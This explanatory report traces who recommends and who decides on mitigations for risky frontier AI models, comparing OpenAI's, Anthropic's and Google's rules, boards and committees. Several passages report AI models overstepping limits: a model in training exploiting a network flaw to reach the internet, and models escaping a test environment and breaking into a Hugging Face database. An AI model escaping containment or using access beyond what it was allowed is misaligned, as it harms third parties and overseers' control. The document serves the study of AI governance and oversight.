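# Who decides whether to change a risky AI model: the chain of accountability from evaluator to board

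## What is decided when tests show that an AI model is risky?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable AI models test new models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also test how a model behaves when it acts on its own, for instance whether it deceives people or works around restrictions. The people who run these tests are called evaluators. Companies do much of the testing internally, as Sweta Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026), but outsiders do some of it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

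When a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, someone has to decide whether to apply a mitigation, which one, and whether the model may go ahead with it or without it. This choice is called a mitigation decision. A mitigation, which companies also call a "safeguard", is a change the company makes to the model, the system around it or who may use it, in order to reduce a risk it has identified. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for such risks, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

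### From a test result to a judgement

The companies try to decide part of this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their rules require stronger mitigations. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if, roughly, it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, so that the company has time to prepare.

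Somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI sets score levels in advance for its automated tests, but a score above the level only indicates that the model may have crossed the threshold. The final judgment rests on all the evidence, including how trustworthy the tests are. Evaluators test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to see the most it can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because other people may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

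The company then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after it has applied its mitigations. Risk acceptance is the formal decision that this remaining risk is tolerable and the model may go ahead. Google also weighs some factors that have little to do with the model itself. It treats a small private release as less risky than a public one, and it considers its own release to add less risk if a rival's public model can already do the same thing with weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows a similar adjustment if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

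Neither company defines "acceptable" with a number. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Two careful people could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model, which is the main reason it matters who decides.

A safety case is meant to make that judgement easier to check. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on such documents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI says it is working towards them, but admits that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

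### The options

A company with a worrying result in hand has roughly eight courses open to it, and it can combine several.

- Train the model further, so that it loses specific dangerous knowledge or behaves better when it acts on its own.
- Train it to refuse dangerous requests. The ability stays in the model, so this works only as long as users fail to find a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the refusal.
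- Put filters around it: separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block whatever looks dangerous.
- Monitor how people use it, and shut out those who abuse it.
- Restrict access to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked, perhaps widening the circle step by step.
- Delay the launch, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its model GPT-6.1 Astra.
- Halt training.
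- Go ahead unchanged.

Unlike the other options, a delay or halt reduces risk only while it lasts. The model is just as capable afterwards, so any lasting benefit depends on what the company does with the time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the pause to harden its research systems and have testers attack them. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. A halt can also cover only some of the work. OpenAI stopped research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet, then assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

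The milder options also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security.

The decision to "go ahead unchanged" can follow either of two findings. If the evaluators found that the model stayed below every threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If they found that it crossed one and the person in charge went ahead anyway, that person has accepted a risk, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

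### The same decision, three times

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. So the decision comes up during training, again before the company's staff start using the model, and again before the public does.

A model can pose risks during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Eight days after the incident, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. On that view, the decision to keep training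 needs its own justification, even if nobody plans to release the model.

Internal deployment means use by the company's own staff, before or without public release. Employees can give a model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so the risk rises before any customer has seen it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models without their usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment. They broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a plane on a test flight crashing onto people who weren't on board.

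Companies treat internal use less strictly than external release. Google requires mitigations against misuse only for external releases, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions address the risk from its own staff. However, once a model has reached one of its thresholds for AI research or for evading human control, Google requires a review before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

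Public release brings the largest number of users and can be hard to undo. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy may be able to remove the safeguards. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can still add filters or close accounts later. Google therefore continues its risk assessments after launch, and new evidence can reopen an earlier decision.

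### Work, authority, responsibility, accountability

Different people may be "in charge" of a mitigation decision in different senses. The engineers who build a filter do the work. Whoever can approve or reject the launch has the authority to decide. The person whose job is to prevent the harm is responsible for the outcome. A head of safety can be in the uncomfortable position of having that responsibility while someone else has the authority to launch.

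*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which is a particular person or body such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, but his definition can also apply to a company.

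Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, possible consequences. Some would say that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens argues that without possible consequences the actor is only supplying information. Besides a fine or a dismissal, the consequences can be a ruined reputation or the forum's power to block or amend the decision. They can also come from a body other than the one that asked the questions, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

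This rules out much of what people call accountability. Publishing test results makes a company more transparent, which helps, but doesn't by itself give anyone in particular the standing to demand an explanation. Consulting outside experts before a launch doesn't qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already done. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organisation to account. A company could show much of the virtue while being subject to very few such arrangements.

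### The chain

In a large AI company, a finding that a model is risky usually goes up through four levels, though the details vary between companies.

| Rung | Passes up | Passes down |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Evidence: what the tests found and how far to trust it | Usually nothing |
| Advisory group or responsible officer | A recommendation, with reasons | Questions, requests for more tests |
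| Chief executive or a delegate | The decision, including any risk acceptance | Orders, staff, computing power, time |
| Board | A report to owners, regulators or the public, where one is due | Questions, demands for information, sometimes an order to reverse the decision |

In this scheme, an advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation but does not make the final decision, so a launch can go ahead even if the group advises against it.

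In an emergency there is no time to wait for a board meeting, so people much less senior than those who decide on a model's release can have the power to interrupt it. Help Net Security describes a rule at OpenAI for alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries. The safety, security and research teams that receive such an alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

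### An invented example

In this invented example, a company called Calder plans to launch a model in two weeks. Its evaluators expected the model to complete about 20% of the hardest exercises in a cyberattack test, but it completed 45%. Calder treats anything above 40% as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold.

Ines, the evaluator, can report this result today or spend five days repeating the test, which would make the figure more reliable but use more than a third of the time left. She reports it that evening, noting that the figure comes from a single round and that a skilled attacker with better tools might get more out of the model than she did.

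The advisory group meets the next morning. It can find that the model did or did not cross the threshold, or ask for more evidence. It asks for the repeat runs, and in the meantime plans as if the model had crossed the threshold. Refusal training would take three weeks. Calder has a filter, but nobody has yet tried hard to break it. Restricted access could start at once. So the group recommends launching on the planned date to 150 vetted security firms only, with monitoring, and holding back the general release until testers have attacked the filter for two weeks. It notes the remaining risk that someone might steal a vetted customer's account.

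The launch date had drawn attention away from another problem, the model's use within Calder. Staff have been using it for a month, which the company allowed based on the 20% forecast. The group has to say whether they should stop, and it recommends cutting the model's internet access for now.

The chief executive can follow this advice, launch to everybody with the untried filter, or postpone the launch. She knows that a large customer has a contract tied to the launch date, and that a rival expects to release a similar model next month. The rival's plan is a weak argument for launching, because a model that isn't out yet doesn't reduce the risk that Calder's would add. She accepts the recommendation but cuts the testing of the filter from two weeks to one and moves six engineers onto it. She also accepts the residual risk, including any problems the second week would have uncovered. The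 advisory group didn't recommend the shorter testing, so she will have to justify it herself.

The board receives a short report four days before the launch. The directors can let the decision stand, ask why one week of testing is enough, or, if Calder's rules give them the power, reinstate the second week. If the report had reached them after the general release, reversing the decision would have meant withdrawing a model that customers were already using.

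## Who recommends and who decides under the companies' written rules?

Calder's chief executive cut the filter's testing to one week, although her advisers had recommended two, and only the board could stop her. OpenAI's written rules give its chief executive much the same freedom. Anthropic's rules used to require two people to make the decision together, and Google doesn't publish who decides. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic changed its rules in 2026, and OpenAI announced that it would do the same.

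### OpenAI: a group advises and one person decides

In an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether a model goes ahead and whether to accept any residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, makes the recommendation.

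The process starts with deciding whether the rules apply. They cover every frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) that OpenAI plans to release. They also cover any agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, that is a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. A change to an existing model counts if it makes the earlier safety reports out of date, for instance if OpenAI publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further. The SAG decides unclear cases, one of the few matters on which it has the final say. It also approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI sets its capability thresholds to match them.

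Once a model is covered, staff run the automated tests and put the results into a "Capabilities Report" for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive" to gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or experts' attempts to misuse the model. If the automated scores stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the SAG may conclude its review without asking for more evidence.

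For a model over a threshold, staff write a "Safeguards Report". It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG then has three choices:

- recommend the launch
- ask for more tests of the safeguards
- find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones, or a more limited launch

OpenAI wants such proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That's sensible up to a point, since decision-makers would soon stop listening to advisers who demanded a halt every time. But it also means the SAG has already made some allowance for the company's plans before its advice reaches the person whose job is to weigh safety against those plans.

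Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so if the members disagree, the chair alone can decide what the group recommends. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but it does not require a vote or a record of dissent.

OpenAI also states that leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, and that the SAG therefore cannot "filibuster". The word suggests that the rule is meant to stop the SAG from blocking a decision by never finishing its review, but the rule has no conditions. It can't exist only for emergencies, because OpenAI has a separate fast track for those, in which the SAG handles a report urgently while its chair coordinates with leadership. On a plain reading, the chief executive could launch a model on which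 the SAG had made no recommendation.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the SAG finds that the safeguards fall short and the chief executive launches the model anyway, the chief executive may have broken the promise or may have judged the safeguards sufficient. The procedure provides no way to tell which, because the chief executive also makes the final judgement on whether the promise has been kept.

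A decent argument for having one person decide is that everyone knows who has to explain the decision, whereas members of a committee with a veto can each blame the others. The chief executive also controls the staff and computing power that mitigations need, and OpenAI explicitly makes leadership responsible for providing them. But the person who accepts the risk also appoints the advisers and has launch dates and revenue to consider. The rules leave it to the board to correct a bad decision.

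OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This can help them tell whether the chief executive followed the advice. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't list the recommendation among the things it will disclose, so the public may not learn whether the SAG favoured a launch.

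### Who does the testing at OpenAI

In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a "preparedness team" that identified, forecast and measured dangerous abilities. The team worked alongside research teams for safety and alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) and teams that monitored how customers used the models.

By the summer of 2026 outsiders could no longer be sure how OpenAI organised this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. The framework of April 2025 doesn't help to settle the question, because it gives detailed duties to the SAG and to leadership but doesn't assign the Capabilities Report to any named team. OpenAI could therefore reorganise its testers without amending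 the framework.

Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether to use outside testers. It works with them if it thinks a launch warrants deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. The SAG can also choose to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the four evaluators that signed agreements in November 2026, get longer and deeper access than this. As ITPro describes their tasks, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for this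 work that cover matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These arrangements improve the evidence evaluators can provide but don't change who makes the final decision.

### What OpenAI changed after 2023

OpenAI created the SAG in the first version of the framework, in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, that version also set up a dedicated preparedness team and limited the development or deployment of a model based on its level of risk.

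The board seems to have been closer to the process under the first version, when the SAG's recommendations reportedly went to leadership and the board at the same time. Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems* is the source for this, and it is only a short summary of press coverage. In the 2025 version, the recommendation goes to leadership, and a board committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports. In its list of changes, OpenAI describes the edits to this part as a clarification of the governance process and doesn't mention the board.

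OpenAI also changed what the SAG has to judge. Staff used to test a model again after adding the safeguards. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed", with some reason, because a jailbreak found a week after the test can make its result worthless. The SAG now looks at each safeguard and how well it works. This probably leads to better assessments, but it also replaces a score with an overall judgement that the risk is "sufficiently" small, which gives both the advisers and the person they advise more discretion.

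### The rulebook for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation".

The new rulebook sets a much lower threshold of harm than the *Preparedness Framework*. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

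However, it's vaguer about who decides. OpenAI writes that if the residual risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but doesn't say who approves it. The company has to document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail, and under that appendix the chief executive or a delegate decides.

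The new rulebook does add the names of the responsible legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice for such models. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. This means an Irish subsidiary answers to European regulators, although under the appendix the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a launch. OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if the Irish directors found a risk unacceptable after the chief executive had accepted it.

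OpenAI reports in this document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice would help evaluators who can't give a clear answer, because an uncertain result then leads to stronger safeguards rather than to an argument about the test. However, OpenAI offers it as an example of its caution and doesn't promise to do it every time.

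By November 2026, OpenAI was reviewing models before each new stage of their life, at more points than either rulebook sets out. OpenAI writes in a blog post that "our determinations may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee. The "may" is odd because, under the *Preparedness Framework*, a report on every covered model goes to the SAG before deployment. The word could be harmless, since reviews at every stage produce many small decisions and a group of senior leaders can't hear them all. It could also mean that the SAG's review has become optional for some decisions that matter. A blog post doesn't amend the framework, so the stricter rule presumably still holds for launches. But the sentence leaves open who makes the determinations in the first place, which someone tracing a decision would need to know.

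### Anthropic: from two deciders to regular risk reports

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, staff wrote a report on what a model could do and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. The reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they made the final decision on whether the model could go ahead. The officer's duties also included interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and telling the board about serious violations.

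This gave Anthropic's officer a stronger position than the SAG has at OpenAI, because the officer shared in the decision, while the SAG only advises and the chief executive can proceed without it. The officer was still a company employee, so the second approval was not independent of the company.

The first version of the policy dates from September 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the policy's structure with version 3.0, which it calls "a comprehensive rewrite" in its public change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals in detail, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models.

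Looking at all deployed models together can reveal a worrying total risk even when each model seems tolerable by itself. But new models arrive between reports, and somebody has to decide when one calls for an extra update. Anthropic revised its approach to these "off-cycle" updates in version 3.3 (May 2026). An earlier revision, in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, a say in outside reviews of the reports.

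Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, shows why it wanted to rely less on thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model crossed a certain threshold for AI research, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company determined that Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

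That avoids much of the strain of reaching a yes-or-no answer. Someone must still write the report and someone must be able to reject it, and who those people are matters more when the assessment is more subjective. Employees have some ways to object. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations and protecting those who report them. It adds reporting channels and lets staff ask informally about a possible violation.

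### Google and the other companies

Google's rules are the least specific of the three about who decides. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves risk acceptance to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a body or a person.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes two internal councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the laboratory's chief operating officer, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The February 2025 version of the framework listed both councils among the bodies that might approve Google's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Version 3.1 describes the thresholds in detail but does not specify who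 applies them, so its "governance function" could be either council or an executive.

About its testers Google is more open. It combines automated safety tests with manual attacks by specialist teams, as Kumari reports.

Other developers have published similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their shared elements, including conditions for halting development, some form of internal and external oversight, and a plan for updating the policy. METR also stresses that each policy is unique, and the companies differ in how precisely they specify who decides. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after receiving a recommendation and supporting documents. Meta's framework from the same month refers to review by "senior-level decision-makers", a term that could cover almost any senior leader.

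| Company and version | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Internal teams; outsiders if OpenAI sees a need | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate, even without the SAG |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | Internal teams | Staff, through their reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named |
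| Google, version 3.1 | Internal teams, including specialist attackers | Not named | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Internal teams, with some outside experts | Staff, with supporting documents | Executive officers or delegates | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal teams, with some outside experts | Not named | Senior-level decision-makers | Not stated |

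Google's staff presumably have a good idea of whose approval they need, even where the decision-maker is marked "Not stated". But an outsider can't check whether the right person gave it, and after a bad decision the company could more easily argue about whose decision it was.

### Who can change the rules

The companies can amend any limit in these documents. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision-making process. The chief executive or a delegate therefore approves changes to the rules that limit the chief executive. OpenAI has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new version.

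More people can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, including the SAG, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's safety committee and the directors of the Irish company "for oversight", which isn't the same as asking for their consent. It publishes those changes with its reasons within 30 days, so the public may find out a month after the change.

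Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was stricter as written. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the people who applied the rules couldn't loosen them on their own.

The rules still changed often despite board approval. Anthropic lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from roughly the last three months. Many of the revisions were minor or clarified the rules, but a few show how a company can adjust a requirement at about the time it becomes inconvenient.

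In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the delay had led to better tests, and it doubled the interval to six months so that evaluators wouldn't have to rush. The lapse was tiny, the explanation is plausible, and the company deserves credit for reporting it, but it still relaxed a deadline after missing it.

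The May 2025 change is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard is a set of protections against the theft of its most capable models. The company had already exempted the standard from having to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been right that hardly any company could stop such insiders, but it should have said so well before a model needed the protection.

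### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

The largest of these changes came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped, in version 3.0, its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

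The argument has some force, because a company that stops doesn't stop its rivals. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and a pledge is meant to hold even when keeping it becomes difficult. The argument also holds only if Anthropic does more good by staying in the race than harm by contributing to it, and Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of that. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had a different worry. He suggested to TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would prompt alarm.

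In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which it said had also been true under version 3.0. That freedom had not been in doubt, but an employee who could once point to a missing safeguard and say that the company had to stop now has to persuade someone that it should.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that later that year the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, after raising the safety and security standards it requires before such training begins. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Critics should take into account that Anthropic was still willing to slow down without the pledge. But the delay lasted about six weeks, and Anthropic had chosen the standard itself. The delay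 doesn't show what Anthropic would do if pausing meant losing its place among the leaders, which is the situation the pledge was meant for.

### OpenAI's overdue rewrite

OpenAI had the opposite problem, because its models changed before its rules did. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two triggers, the break-in at Hugging Face and a finding that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

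OpenAI had, in a way, anticipated this in its 2025 framework, where it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. By default, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. At the end of September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practices for training. It appears it had not published a new *Preparedness Framework* by late November, when Kumari still described the company's testing under that name.

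OpenAI did specify safeguards, but in an announcement about a particular model, when it was already preparing to release that model. That is a poor time to decide how much safety is enough. Rules made in advance are valuable mainly because the people who write them don't yet know what the company will have to give up to follow them.

Some of the new requirements took effect before the rewrite. OpenAI made its expanded monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. From 7 August it also applied the monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged to reporters that the model that broke into Hugging Face had run without such monitoring because the company had underestimated what the model could do. In this case OpenAI used its freedom to change the rules quickly to make them stricter,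 and a slow process of board approval might have delayed the monitoring. A company could keep that benefit by letting executives tighten a rule at once while requiring the board's consent to loosen one, but none of the amendment procedures described here makes that distinction.

### When a rival releases a risky model

Some of the rules allow the company to relax a requirement without amending anything. The trigger is a competitor's behaviour.

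OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on the conditions already described, but it must share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

The duty to acknowledge the change publicly constrains OpenAI, since companies don't like to announce that they have lowered their safeguards. But whenever the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A risky release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause, and OpenAI's rules don't require it to announce anything in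 that case.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. In a hypothetical case where a competitor's filter blocks 30% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 95%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 40% and still have the stronger safeguard. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, and the SAG and the chief executive assess whether OpenAI meets it.

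Google's rules allow for what rivals' public models can already do, based on the same reasoning. Anthropic's test for pausing depends on its lead over competitors, so the test can matter even if those competitors are careful.

Such clauses have some justification, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a similar model may annoy legitimate users and prevent little harm. But the comparison is rarely that simple. A second model brings the ability to new users and has different weaknesses, and the rival may soon fix or withdraw its own model. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its safeguards a little in response to the others and truthfully report that its own step hardly changed the overall risk.

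## What can the board do, and what does it get to know?

If a company lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, hardly anyone inside it except the directors can overrule the chief executive. A board of directors legally controls a corporation and hires its chief executive. It can have four powers over a risky model: to demand information, to reverse a decision, to delay a release until it is satisfied, and to replace the chief executive. Calder's directors, for example, would have reversed a decision by restoring the second week of filter testing.

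Replacing the chief executive can throw a company into crisis, whereas a two-week delay costs some revenue and is easy to end. But a board can't use any of these powers sensibly if it doesn't know what is going on. It also matters whether a launch needs the board's approval or the board can only reverse it, because a launch that doesn't need approval will go ahead if the directors are busy or nobody has told them there is anything to review.

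### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, and at first it was hardly independent. OpenAI (2024) named five senior employees to the committee, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness, along with four directors, one of whom was the chief executive, Sam Altman. So six of the nine members worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

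Altman left the committee that September, as TIME reported. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of four directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new safety framework with clear criteria for launches. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the committee no vote on amendments, so if that is the framework OpenAI meant, the promise lasted less than a year.

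The committee's position became much stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit that controls it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the change, and they used that power to obtain conditions. Under state law, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

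The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the nonprofit. The committee can require mitigations, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would stop the release. On safety and security issues, the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, called these two conditions "silver linings".

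OpenAI can't drop these conditions the way it can amend its own framework. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court resolves disputes about it, and the Foundation has to notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. If this means that a launch needs the committee's consent, it is much stronger than the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the committee can review decisions and the board "may reverse" them "where necessary". The framework predates the restructuring and refers to a single board, so it does not specify which of the two current boards can reverse a decision.

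Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum says the committee's remit covers model "development and deployment", which should include training and internal use, but the only drastic measure it mentions is halting a release.

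The PBC's board can replace the chief executive, as boards can in most companies. The Foundation can do this indirectly, because it alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The memorandum describes only the power of appointment as "sole", so it is unclear whether someone else could also remove directors.

### What the committee hears

The *Preparedness Framework* promises the SSC "visibility into processes", which is worth little by itself because a director can understand how a process works without knowing its recent findings. The committee can also require reports, but under OpenAI's rules these come from the chief executive or a delegate, so the committee gets its evidence from the person whose decision it is reviewing.

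Calder's chief executive could have written to her directors, perhaps truthfully, that testers had attacked the filter for a week and found no serious problems. The directors would have no reason to ask about a second week of testing unless they knew that the advisers had recommended one. A right to demand reports helps people who already suspect that something is missing, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require leadership to tell the committee about decisions that depart from the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

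The committee does have other sources. In 2024 OpenAI promised it regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, but did not say who would choose them. Under the 2025 conditions, Kolter can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information the PBC's directors receive. This stops the company from telling one board more than the other, but management could still withhold information from both.

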